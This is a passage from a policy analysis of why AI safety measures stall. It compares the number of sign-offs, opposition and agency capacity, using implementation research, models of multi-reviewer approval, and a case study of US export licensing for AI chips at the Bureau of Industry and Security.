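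The number of veto points is only one part of the third of the six conditions, along with penalties, incentives and the choice of agency. The law's drafters can address the first three conditions, but the last three depend mostly on later politics. An AI testing law that needed only one sign-off could still fail if the agency's leaders did not believe in testing.

By 1986, researchers had applied the framework to 24 cases, including coastal protection in California and new colleges in Norway. Sabatier was judging his own theory, although he and Mazmanian had chosen only seven of the cases. He found that support from the agency in charge was probably the condition that mattered most consistently. He also admitted that it had been a mistake to emphasise clear objectives, because very few programmes had them.

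Veto points also mattered for the California coastal commissions, which were better at protecting scenic views than at giving the public access to beaches. They could protect views on their own legal authority, but access required the cooperation of at least half a dozen other agencies. A difference in leadership is unlikely to explain the result, because the same commissions did both jobs, but a difference in opposition might, since a path to the beach may have to cross somebody's land.

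The two most successful cases, the coastal commissions and Britain's Open University, had relatively few veto points. They also had sympathetic officials, adequate money and a good theory, so they cannot show which of these factors led to their success.

Sabatier also found that some apparent failures looked better after ten years than after four, though AI safety measures may not have that long to improve. For example, early evaluations of an American programme for disadvantaged schoolchildren revealed serious flaws, and its supporters used the findings to strengthen the law.

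### Delay without a refusal

An agency's support matters partly because people who dislike a measure can obstruct it without refusing a sign-off. Eugene Bardach, who studied American social programmes in the 1970s, called such manoeuvres "games". A working paper by Quade (1980) describes several. Some players divert a programme's money to other purposes, which are often just as worthy. Others get unsympathetic people into senior posts at the enforcing agency, or write regulations that permit existing practices and lighten the penalties. They can also set a high threshold for violations and leave the agency with the whole burden of proof. Simpler games include token compliance and procrastination.

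A developer could obstruct an AI testing agency by handing over an outdated model or by delaying answers to the agency's questions until after the release date. Requiring fewer sign-offs would not help, because neither tactic involves withholding a sign-off.

A programme's supporters can also damage it. In what Bardach called the "Piling On" game, a programme's early success attracts groups that care little about its purpose but want to use its popularity. They add their own aims until the original one gets lost or the coalition breaks up. An AI testing office that found a dangerous flaw in a famous model might then have to take on copyright, children's chatbots and job losses with the same twenty engineers. Bowen's advice to package sign-offs together carries this risk, because each new partner may bring another task.

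Bardach gave the number of participants some weight. He blamed "many actors all maneuvering with and against each other", and a programme with more participants has more people who might maneuver. But he thought the damage came from what they were trying to gain, whereas Pressman and Wildavsky thought a programme could fail even when everyone involved supported it.

### Agencies designed to be slow

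Opponents can start even earlier, while legislators are still designing the agency. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in his 1989 chapter *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* that the winning side usually has to compromise with the losers to pass its law, and the losers use the compromise to weaken the new agency. They ask for procedures that let them present evidence, appeal and delay. They also ask that the agency justify its decisions with "objective" assessments of the consequences and that politicians be able to intervene. Each request may sound reasonable, and some of these procedures may catch real mistakes, but together they slow the agency down.

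The agency's supporters add to the problem. They know they may lose the next election, so they write detailed rules that a hostile government would find hard to change, but those rules also restrict the agency while its supporters are in power. Presidents then add another layer of rules to bring the agency under their own control.

One of Moe's examples is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety. Labour groups burdened it with cumbersome mechanisms to force it to act, while business secured a fragmented structure through compromise. According to *The White House Review Programs*, a chapter in a history of OSHA, the law placed the agency in an executive department, which made it likely that employers would lobby the White House to restrain it. Employers did so, and the White House responded in the 1970s as the political balance moved against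 worker protection.

If Moe is right, opposition creates many of the sign-offs, and a reformer who abolishes them without weakening the opponents may find similar ones in the next bill. But his chapter relies on three American regulators, and it explains Oakland less well because that programme began with little visible conflict.

### Too few people to do the work

Measures can also stall when nobody opposes them. In *The How We Need Now*, Pahlka and Greenway (2024) argue that the US government often lacks the capacity to carry out what its leaders decide. One of their examples is a law that changed how Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pays doctors. The law allowed small practices to form "virtual groups". Agency staff took this as an order to build a social network for doctors, and would have spent scarce time and money on it. A technology specialist on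 loan from the White House doubted this reading and checked with the lawyers who draft bills for the House of Representatives. They confirmed that Congress only wanted to let small practices report their data together.

She had bypassed the agency's office for dealing with Congress because she expected that her question would never get through it. The rescue therefore depended on a skilled person and skipping a sign-off.

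Pahlka and Greenway treat capacity and procedure as connected problems. The Defense Department's purchasing framework grew from seven pages to more than 2,000, and staff who have to follow it have less time to judge whether a purchase makes sense. Hiring more people is therefore only part of Pahlka and Greenway's remedy. On a panel described in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Rebuilding state capacity for inclusive economic transformation*, Pahlka called for "further dismantling the administrative state in service of state capacity" before anyone rushes to rebuild it.

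Some of the best evidence on capacity comes from a single sign-off, the review of draft federal regulations that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) carries out for the president. Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016), in *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, examined more than 22,000 of these reviews. Politics affected how long they took, but so did capacity, with reviews taking longer when OIRA was short of staff and overworked. The shortage made it harder for presidents to speed up even their own priority rules. The same office had to approve every rule, so the number of sign-offs cannot explain why its reviews slowed down.

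Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, studied 5,161 proposed rules from 152 agencies in the first terms of Presidents Bush, Obama and Trump. He measured each agency's capacity before the president took office, so that the president's investment in favoured agencies could not distort the result. Agencies with low capacity were less likely to finish their rules, and strong presidential control did not make up for it. This counts against blaming opposition alone, since presidential control should help to overcome resistance inside an agency. But agencies with few skilled staff may differ in other ways, such as handling harder subjects.

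A small loss of staff can cause a large delay. Suppose requests reach an office at random, a per week on average, and the office handles them one at a time and can complete c per week. If handling times also vary at random, the standard formula for the average time T from request to answer, in weeks, is

T = 1 / (c − a)

If an agency receives eight requests a week and has capacity for ten, an answer takes half a week. If capacity falls to nine, an answer takes a week, and at 8.5 it takes two weeks. A 15 percent loss of capacity therefore quadruples the delay, even though each request still needs only one sign-off. If capacity falls to eight or below, the backlog keeps growing.

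New AI laws could create such backlogs from the start. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* page warns that US states are taking on large implementation tasks without the AI expertise that federal agencies and major private employers typically have.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when one thing changes and the others stay the same.

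| Change | If the count matters most | If capacity matters most | If opposition matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the sign-offs disappear | The measure moves much faster. | It moves faster only if staff gain time for the remaining work. | Little changes while the opponent still has one way to block it. |
| A quarter of the staff leave | Little changes. | Delays grow sharply. | Little changes unless the agency can no longer answer objections. |
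| One determined opponent gains access to the minister | The odds fall at one sign-off among many. | Little changes. | The measure stalls. |

Research on American regulation offers a partial test of the first row. Legal scholars have long argued that added procedures "ossify" rulemaking, making it slow and rigid. In 2002 Stuart Shapiro compared matched states with different procedural hurdles. He found that partisan factors affected the pace of rulemaking but procedures did not, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012). In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) studied Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990 and called the evidence for a serious or widespread slowdown "mixed at best".

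Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the ossification claim was about high-stakes, controversial rules. He argued that every study of economically significant rules had found that the process takes many years and ties up much of an agency's scarce resources. An average over 2,718 Interior Department rules could easily hide that. If he is right, procedures cause most of their harm when somebody has a strong reason to use them. The Interior Department study is also an indirect test of the effect of sign-offs, because a duty to hold a hearing or publish an analysis adds work without necessarily adding a sign-off.

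### How sign-offs help opponents

Defenders of Pressman and Wildavsky can reply that extra veto points let opponents win more easily, because opponents can stop a measure by winning at any one of them. Moe himself, in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), describes American policymaking as "filled with veto points", which makes blocking new laws relatively easy.

Suppose the effort needed to win over any one official is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, for either side. With one sign-off, each side expects to need 50 units. With nine, the supporters must win over all nine officials and expect to need 450 units, while an opponent who can identify the easiest one to win over expects to need only 10.

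An opponent willing to spend 100 will block the measure however many sign-offs it needs. An opponent willing to spend only 20 has a 20 percent chance of blocking a measure that needs one sign-off, but an 87 percent chance if it needs nine. Cutting sign-offs should therefore help most against opponents who are mildly determined or short of money.

Opponents can also slow an agency by adding to its workload. In the example of the office that can handle ten requests a week, objections that raised its workload from eight to nine would double the wait, as would losing a tenth of its capacity. Pahlka and Greenway describe how this can become a cycle in which opponents use procedures to attack an agency's decisions, the agency protects itself with more detailed procedures, and those give opponents more to attack.

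Veto points can also protect a safety agency once it exists. Moe notes that defending an agency takes a weaker coalition than creating it, because opponents would have to pass a new law to change it. Supporters of an AI testing agency might therefore want fewer veto points before it exists and more afterwards.

### Comparisons that could separate the causes

A good test changes one cause and holds the others steady. To isolate the effect of the number of sign-offs, an agency could drop one approval for some types of request and keep it for similar ones. To isolate the effect of agency capacity, researchers could compare delays, such as those in licensing AI chip exports, between offices that a hiring freeze hit harder and offices it hit less. Opposition is harder to isolate because opponents choose their targets. Measuring the effect of the lobbying against the May 2026 US order on AI testing,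 for example, would require comparing that order with a similar one that nobody lobbied against.

To test whether opposition and the number of sign-offs interact, researchers can compare contested and uncontested measures, each with few and with many sign-offs. If extra sign-offs delay contested measures by two years and uncontested ones by two weeks, much of the delay comes from the combination of opposition and many sign-offs. If they delay both by the same amount, the number of sign-offs causes delay whether or not anyone objects.

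The history of individual files would help too. A file that spent three weeks in each of ten offices points to the number of sign-offs as the cause of delay, and one that came back four times with new objections points to opposition. A file that lay unopened for five months suggests a shortage of staff, but an official who wants to block a measure can also ignore it and claim to be overworked. If the other files on the same desk also waited five months, the official was probably overworked, but if only that one did, somebody was probably holding it back.

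## The view that sign-offs prevent error and abuse

Defenders of sign-offs accept that approvals take time, but they argue that each one is also a chance for somebody to catch a mistake or block an abuse of power, and that counting only the delays misses this. An official who refuses to sign may be right. When the EDA turned down the Port of Oakland's request for more money, it delayed the hangar, but it also kept public money away from a project whose tenant was starting to promise fewer jobs.

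### Separated powers

The argument is much older than the research on Oakland. James Madison and Alexander Hamilton wrote newspaper essays to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution, which divides power among a president, two houses of Congress and the courts. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison argued that the people in each branch should have both the legal means and the personal motives to resist the others. He considered elections the main control on a government, but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions".

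*The Federalist 62* (1788), which scholars also generally attribute to Madison, argues that a second chamber makes it harder to seize power because plotters must win over both chambers, when corrupting one might otherwise be enough. The protection depends on how different the chambers are, so the essay recommends making them as unlike as they can be while still working together. It also admits that the check may sometimes be "injurious as well as beneficial".

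In *The Federalist 73* (1788), Hamilton defended the president's veto as a guard against mistakes as well as abuse. He thought a legislature might act in haste or in a passing mood, but that people in different situations were unlikely to have the same bad idea at the same time. He conceded that a veto would defeat "a few good laws" but expected it to stop more bad ones. He also expected it to deter bad proposals even when it wasn't used, because legislators who foresaw an obstacle would not try their worst schemes. If he was right, sign-offs prevent more harm than the number of refusals suggests.

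### Backups and bottlenecks

The political scientist Martin Landau brought a similar argument to public administration in 1969, four years before *Implementation* came out. His article opens with an emergency landing he had lived through. Something had gone wrong with the rudder, but the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft, because an airliner is "a very redundant system". In Landau's view, reformers who wanted to remove all duplication from government were removing the same kind of protection.

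*Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the military purchasing blog Acquisition Talk, quotes Landau citing the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that unreliable parts can make up a highly reliable whole. Each added backup multiplies the chance of failure by a fraction. If one reviewer misses a dangerous flaw 30 percent of the time, two independent reviewers both miss it 9 percent of the time, and three all miss it 2.7 percent of the time.

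The same multiplication of probabilities made the Oakland project look hopeless because every office had to agree, whereas here only one of the three reviewers has to notice the problem.

Landau also thought duplication was necessary for finding errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that in an organisation with the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected". The blog's example is the US Defense Department, which was paying more than $400 million per rocket launch on average and had little to compare that with until SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million. By this reasoning, two institutes should test the same AI model, since a disagreement between them would reveal a mistake that neither could find alone. That supports duplicating the tests, but it does not follow that each institute should have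 a veto.

Existing duplication was not necessarily designed as a safeguard. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), notes that the US government had eighty programmes for domestic economic development alone, and traces such overlaps mainly to congressional committees protecting their jurisdictions.

### Three reviewers

The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out what different approval procedures do to good and bad proposals. In the model in Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), every reviewer wants the same thing but makes mistakes. A "hierarchy" passes a proposal up a chain and accepts it only if everyone approves. A "polyarchy" accepts it as soon as any one reviewer approves. A committee of n reviewers accepts it if at least k of them approve. If each approves with probability p, and their errors are independent,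 the probability h that the committee accepts the proposal is

h = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n.

Suppose each reviewer approves a good proposal with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.3. The last column of the table assumes that half the proposals are good and that reviewers in a hierarchy or polyarchy stop reviewing once the outcome is settled.

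| Procedure | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Average number of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Three in series, all must approve | 0.73 | 0.03 | 2.05 |
| Committee, two of three must approve | 0.97 | 0.22 | 3 |
| Any one of three can approve | 0.999 | 0.66 | 1.65 |

Three reviewers in series let through about a tenth as many bad proposals as one reviewer does, but they also reject 27 percent of the good ones. The committee makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, but takes three times the work. Adding reviewers can reduce the conflict between the two kinds of error. A committee of five, any four of whom can approve, accepts 92 percent of good proposals and 3 percent of bad ones. It is about as strict with bad proposals as three reviewers in series, but it rejects far fewer good ones because one mistaken refusal no longer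 blocks a proposal. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if reviews cost nothing, an organisation could easily reach perfect decisions by adding more of them.

The model does not show that serial approval is better in general. In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz compared hierarchies with polyarchies and found the conditions that favour polyarchies more plausible than those that favour hierarchies.

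All these figures assume independent errors, as the Oakland calculation did. Suppose instead that in a fifth of bad proposals the developer's test report hides the flaw, and all three reviewers rely on that report. They all approve those proposals, and each approves 12.5 percent of the other bad ones, so each still approves 30 percent of bad proposals overall. Three reviewers in series then let through about 20 percent of bad proposals, compared with 2.7 percent if their errors were independent. Adding a fourth reviewer who relies on the same report would hardly lower that rate.

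The linked sign-offs that Bowen hoped for would therefore do less to prevent error and abuse than independent ones. If seventy offices approve a measure because the leadership backs it, the sponsor gets all the signatures, but they amount to little more than one check.

### Approving a risky act and approving a safety rule

The value of an extra veto depends on what needs approval. If a developer needs a sign-off to release a model, or a manufacturer needs one to export chips, a reviewer can block the release or export by refusing or never answering, so each added veto favours caution. But when the sign-off is for a safety rule, such as a law requiring tests before release, each added veto makes it more likely that the rule fails and companies go on releasing untested models.

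The same person can reasonably want many vetoes over model releases and few over safety rules. Suppose this person believes that releasing a dangerous model does ten units of harm, while releasing a safe one does one unit of good. The three reviewers from the previous example consider 100 releases, half of them safe, and 100 proposed safety rules. Half of the rules would each prevent ten units of harm, and the rest would achieve nothing and cost one unit each.

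| Procedure | Net value of the decisions on 100 releases | Net value of the decisions on 100 safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | −105 | +435 |
| All three must approve | +23 | +363 |
| Two of three must approve | −59 | +475 |
| Any one of three can approve | −279 | +467 |

Someone who thinks a dangerous model does much more harm than needless delay should want unanimity for releases and a majority for safety rules, because the worse mistakes are wrongly approving a release and wrongly rejecting a rule. Someone who thinks needless delay is ten times as harmful could just as consistently want the reverse. Much of the argument over how many sign-offs AI needs is about which of these mistakes does more harm.

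Hamilton's defence of the veto looks weaker when applied to AI. He thought American legislatures changed their laws too often, so an institution that kept things as they were would usually do more good than harm. But AI models keep changing even when a new law is blocked.

One measure can contain both kinds of sign-off. A law that requires a licence for each shipment of chips needs approvals before it takes effect, and those favour inaction. Once the law is in force, each shipment needs approval, which favours caution. A supporter of the law could sensibly try to cut the approvals needed before it takes effect and keep those needed for shipments. Sign-offs delay orders to stop something just as they delay safety rules. If an order withdrawing a model from use, like the one the US Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in June 2026, needed more sign-offs, the model would stay available for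 longer.

### A veto for researchers

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a 2026 paper on military uses of AI research, argues for adding vetoes over risky acts. It objects that universities and companies write ethics statements and impact assessments, but nobody has the authority to stop a harmful transfer. An institution that holds back on its own loses money and influence to less scrupulous competitors. The paper therefore calls for formal, legally protected vetoes, which universities could write into licences and funders could make a condition of grants.

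The veto would cover the transfer and deployment of research, but researchers would remain free to investigate and publish. Only listed dangers would trigger it, such as weapons that select targets without meaningful human control, or mass surveillance of political opponents and ethnic minorities. The paper sketches a university committee of three researchers, two ethics or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. Five of the eight votes would block a transfer. The committee would decide within 30 days, publish its reasons and review every veto each year. Researchers could appeal to a separate board.

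By a rough estimate using Sah and Stiglitz's formula, the committee would pass nearly every harmless transfer but also 19 percent of harmful ones, if its members judged independently and were as accurate as the reviewers above. If any three members could block a transfer, the committee would pass only about 1 percent of harmful transfers but would stop about 4 percent of harmless ones. The five-vote rule therefore reflects considerable fear that a committee might suppress legitimate research. The committee also acts only when somebody asks it to, so a transfer that nobody notices would go ahead.

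The paper is inconsistent about scope. It exempts publication, but its model grant condition would require the committee to review work on autonomous systems before researchers publish it. The power to delay publication is much greater than power over a licence, and would be easier to abuse.

The paper cites institutional review boards as a precedent. These committees must approve federally funded research on human subjects in the United States. The government introduced the current system after the 1972 exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which public health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The boards are good evidence that researchers can routinely work under a binding veto, but weaker evidence that a veto can control military use, because they review how researchers treat their subjects and have no authority over how others later use the findings.

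### Shared responsibility and unexplained refusals

An extra signature can make everyone less careful. A reviewer who knows that two colleagues will also read a file may skim it, and each may assume that another has checked the difficult part. If three reviewers must all approve a proposal, and each becomes careless enough to approve 70 percent of bad ones, together they let through 34 percent, more than one careful reviewer who approves 30 percent. Sah and Stiglitz's model omits this effect because it holds each person's error rate fixed across procedures.

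The political scientist Scott Sagan raised the same problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at nuclear plants. He argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make a plant less safe, because they might all fail for the same reason, leave the work to one another, or make managers confident enough to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards in *How a System Backfires* (2008), and the results supported two of these three hypotheses. Bunn replied to Sagan in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* (2004) that his arguments show a need to think carefully about numbers, but do not show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Likewise, carelessness among reviewers has to be severe before three sign-offs work worse than one,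 but much milder carelessness can still remove much of the benefit of the extra reviewers.

Requiring many sign-offs can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible after a failure. If a dangerous model gets past six offices, each can say that the other five approved it too. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* calls this "organized irresponsibility" and therefore proposes one committee with a binding veto instead of more offices with a vague duty to consider ethics. It supports this with a small mathematical model in which the enforceable share of responsibility shrinks as the chain of actors grows. With the paper's default numbers, the share is about 13 percent for six actors. A binding veto raises it to 100 percent, but only because the model assumes that value, so the calculation is not evidence that a real committee would take responsibility.

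It can be as hard to tell who is responsible for a refusal as for an approval. Officials who leave a file unopened do not have to explain why, and people with a formal veto may also prefer not to use it openly. Hamilton observed that a British king would use all his influence to "strangle" an unwelcome bill before it reached him, so that he never had to reject it in public. Madison also worried that an executive with an absolute veto might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

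The US Constitution requires a president who rejects a bill to return it to Congress with objections, and two-thirds of each house can then pass it anyway. Hamilton expected presidents to use this power more readily than an absolute veto, since sending a bill back for reconsideration gives less offence than killing it. Reasons also make a refusal more useful to the person who receives it. A developer who learns that a model failed a particular security test can fix the fault and apply again. Without a reason, the developer cannot tell whether to repair the model, wait for a new minister or go to court, and outsiders cannot tell whether the official found a danger or was favouring a competitor.

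## Controls on AI chips

US controls on exports of advanced AI chips are a good test of the four views because they are already in force and records of them exist. They need sign-offs at more than one stage. The government decides by law or regulation which exports need a licence, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then decides on each application.

### The licensing procedure

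Under *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has nine days for a first check of an export licence application. It can approve the export, give notice that it intends to refuse, return the application because no licence is needed, or refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. These departments may review any application, though they can tell BIS that they don't need to see certain types. Each has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law behind them.

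If the departments disagree, the application goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair is a Commerce civil servant. The chair hears the departments and usually decides alone. A department that still objects can appeal to a committee of political appointees, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the president.

| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
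| First check | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Review | State, Defense and Energy make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair decides | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | Any department that disagrees | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | Any department that disagrees | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 | 85 |
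| Time to appeal to the president | Any department that disagrees | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to exactly 90 days, the limit for settling an application or sending it to the president. But some time doesn't count toward the limit, including time spent on questions to the applicant, some checks on the foreign buyer and consultations with other governments.

A department that sends no recommendation within its 30 days counts as having no objection to whatever BIS decides, and BIS can still refuse the licence. An older export law, which Justia reproduces, gave departments 20 days and treated silence as no objection to approval. There is no such rule for silence from BIS itself. It is supposed to finish within 90 days, but if it misses that deadline, the exporter does not get a licence automatically and has to keep waiting.

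Four departments take part, but a licence strictly needs only BIS's sign-off. The other three departments can force a dispute and together can outvote Commerce on appeal, but none can block a licence alone. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the procedure is closer to a committee than to a chain of reviewers who must all approve.

Disputes have also been rare. Mi-Yong Kim chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to June 2021 and later described its work in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. Traditionally, about 1 percent of applications reached the committee, and 5 to 10 percent of its decisions were appealed to the next level. With 38,000 applications a year, that would mean about 380 disputes and 19 to 38 appeals. But Kim says the committee's caseload grew sharply after the government restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, because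 the new rules were unclear about what to approve. Applications to export chips to China may well be disputed more often than the average application.

### Longer waits with the same reviewers

BIS took 38 days on average to process an application in 2023 and 62 days in 2025. Both figures come from the agency's annual reports to Congress, as cited in Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*. Over the same period, the number of applications BIS processed fell by almost a fifth, from about 38,000 to 30,500.

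The same four departments reviewed applications in both years, under a procedure from President Clinton's executive order *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). The number of formal reviewers therefore cannot explain why licences took longer, but it might explain part of the 38 days that a licence took before the slowdown.

The official average covers every kind of export and probably counts only the applications that BIS has finished. It can hide very long waits. If nine out of ten applications took 40 days and the tenth took 260, the average would be 62 days.

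The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, surveyed American technology exporters between January and March 2026 for its report *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. About two-thirds of the 31 usable responses came from semiconductor firms. More than half of respondents reported an average license review time of over 180 days, a third reported over 300, and only 22 percent reported an average within the 90-day limit.

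The survey has clear weaknesses, most of which CSIS itself lists. Three industry associations distributed it, firms with bad experiences had more reason to answer, nearly all respondents were large firms, and nobody could check their figures. Each firm also counts once, however many applications it filed. The survey is good evidence that some chip exporters wait far longer than the official average, but it doesn't reliably show how many do.

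### The bottleneck

A shortage of staff is one possible cause. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that BIS's licensing arm had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Between 2013 and 2023, the number of applications it processed rose by 53 percent, which raised the load from roughly 114 applications per position to 174. BIS as a whole gained 182 positions, but almost all of them went to enforcement and to a new office for communications technology. BIS had last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016.

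This long squeeze cannot be the whole explanation, because BIS still answered in 38 days on average in 2023, near the end of it. Among later developments, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, mentions significant staff turnover and a long government shutdown. In a July 2026 letter to the heads of Commerce and BIS, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that Commerce had lost about 20 percent of its staff. That figure covers the whole department, and she asked how many people had left BIS. BIS received an extra $44 million for 2026, but the money was for enforcement.

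There is also evidence of a bottleneck at the top of the agency. Several companies in the CSIS survey said that applications for China seemed to be stuck at the final approval stage, waiting for policy guidance from BIS leadership. Warren cited press reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, was stalling applications in order to review large numbers of documents. Warren is a Democrat and a critic of the administration, and the companies could only infer what was happening inside BIS. But Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) also reported a lack of policy direction and a loss of staff at BIS.

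Zheng's survey for the US-China Business Council found something similar. Thirty percent of respondents thought that BIS largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47 percent for the other export control agencies. The council represents American companies that do business in China, and it surveyed only 31 of them, in July 2026, so the 17-point gap represents about five companies at most. The respondents want faster licences, so they have a reason to complain about delay, but it is less clear that they have a reason to blame BIS more than the Defense Department.

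If Kessler was reviewing applications personally, he had in effect added a sign-off that the regulation does not mention. Defenders of the Oakland argument could cite this as support, but the harm would come from delay, not a higher chance of refusal. One person reviewing all 30,500 applications a year would have to clear about 120 every working day. Reviewing one in ten would still mean 12 a day, on top of running the agency.

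The CSIS data show signs of both general overwork and a hold on certain applications. Firms with China as a main market reported a median review time of 210 days, and the others reported 135, which is also well over the limit. This is weak evidence, because the second group had only seven firms and applications for China may be harder to judge, but it is consistent with an agency that was short of capacity overall and had no settled policy on China.

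### What the reviewers could see

The other departments are there to catch mistakes, which they can do only if they have the relevant information. GAO found that BIS kept this information in several classified and unclassified systems. BIS kept its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a classified site that only a few people at the Defense and Energy Departments could open, and Energy officials did not always know that a report existed.

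Some reviewers who lacked documents recommended denial because a formal dispute would oblige everybody to share what they knew. A missing document could therefore add a decision point and up to two weeks, even when nobody objected to the export. Cutting the number of reviewers would remove this delay, but giving them the documents would also remove it and would keep the check.

BIS also weakened the check by removing licence conditions after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. Defense officials identified seven licences changed this way. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five, and said those conditions repeated promises the exporter had made or did not apply to the sale. The Defense Department learned of the changes only by looking up old licences while reviewing new ones.

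Commerce accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including ones calling for a staffing plan and access to information for the other departments. In December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and GAO lists all four as open.

### What a stalled licence does

Chips that need a licence can't be exported until it is approved, so someone who wants to slow the spread of advanced computing might welcome every delay reported in the CSIS survey.

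Delays are a crude form of control. They also affect sales to allies, and they depend on a backlog that new staff or a new policy could clear. They are also hard to challenge. If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must tell the applicant in writing, normally with its specific reasons and any changes that might reverse the decision. The applicant then has 20 days to respond and can later appeal. Without a decision, the applicant gets no explanation and no chance to respond or appeal. Some firms in the CSIS survey had hired lawyers with personal connections at BIS just to find out where their applications stood.

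The government can also exempt some exports from licensing. In July 2026 BIS issued a rule that gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment. According to Warren, the rule allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, to obtain advanced AI chips without a licence.

Inaction at BIS blocks a sale that is waiting for a licence, but it lets sales continue when the pending decision is whether to add the buyer to the Entity List, the agency's blacklist of foreign companies. A company that is not on the list can go on buying many products until BIS adds it. BIS added 465 names in 2023. Miller & Chevalier count 143 in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, and Warren cites reports that BIS declined to add more than 100 companies despite security concerns about them.

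### Rules that an administration can issue and withdraw

General rules about chips have stalled at several different points.

| Measure | Sign-offs needed before it takes effect | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Commerce and others inside the administration | Published in January 2025, then withdrawn by announcement in May |
| Duty to report large training runs | Commerce and others inside the administration, after public comment | Proposed in September 2024 and not final when the government changed in January 2025 |
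| Duty to identify foreign cloud customers | Commerce and others inside the administration, after public comment | Proposed in January 2024 and not final when the government changed |
| Chip Security Act | Committee leaders, both houses of Congress and the president, then a Commerce rule | Cleared for the annual defence bill in December 2026, but not yet law |
| Easing of some chip sales to China | The administration, then a licence for each sale | In force since January 2026 |

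The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of the controls on AI chips. BIS released it on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into three tiers. Countries in the first would need no licence for advanced chips, those in the second could expect approval, and those in the third, which included China, could expect refusal. The rule also covered some model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and was meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad to get around the controls.

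On 13 May, two days before full compliance was due, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would replace it. More than a year later, Miller & Chevalier found that BIS had still not formally rescinded the rule. BIS did not enforce it, had not published a replacement, and was applying the earlier licence requirements instead.

The number of sign-offs explains little here, because the rule had already obtained every sign-off it needed for publication. It failed when an election changed the leadership that all those sign-offs depended on. The slow clean-up afterwards seems to reflect a lack of capacity or direction more than the number of sign-offs, since the new leadership had no reason to keep a rule it had already rejected.

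The day after the Diffusion Rule, BIS published another chip rule, which required chip manufacturers and packaging companies to check their customers more carefully. That rule remains in effect. Both rules presumably needed much the same internal approvals. The Diffusion Rule set limits for most of the world and was controversial immediately, while the second rule mostly added checks to existing controls. One pair of rules is weak evidence, but these two differed far more in the opposition they faced than in the number of sign-offs they needed.

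Opposition can also come from a party with no formal role in approving a rule. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its controls to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. Less than two months later, it suspended the rule for a year because of trade negotiations with China. The Chinese government doesn't sign off on American regulations, but it had something to offer in the negotiations, which gave it an informal veto.

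### Reporting training runs and identifying cloud customers

Two other proposals would have given the government information about who was using large amounts of computing power. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required Commerce to collect reports from companies that trained very large AI models. In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule under which developers would report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations, including their safety tests and how they protected the model from theft. Owners of very large computing clusters would also report.

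President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. Comments, revisions and internal review had used up the few months available. The proposal needed few sign-offs and no vote in Congress, but it depended on continued support from the White House.

The cloud proposal goes back further, to January 2021. On the last full day of his first term, Trump gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Commerce published its proposal three years later, in January 2024, after the Biden administration had added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. A year later, this rule was not final either.

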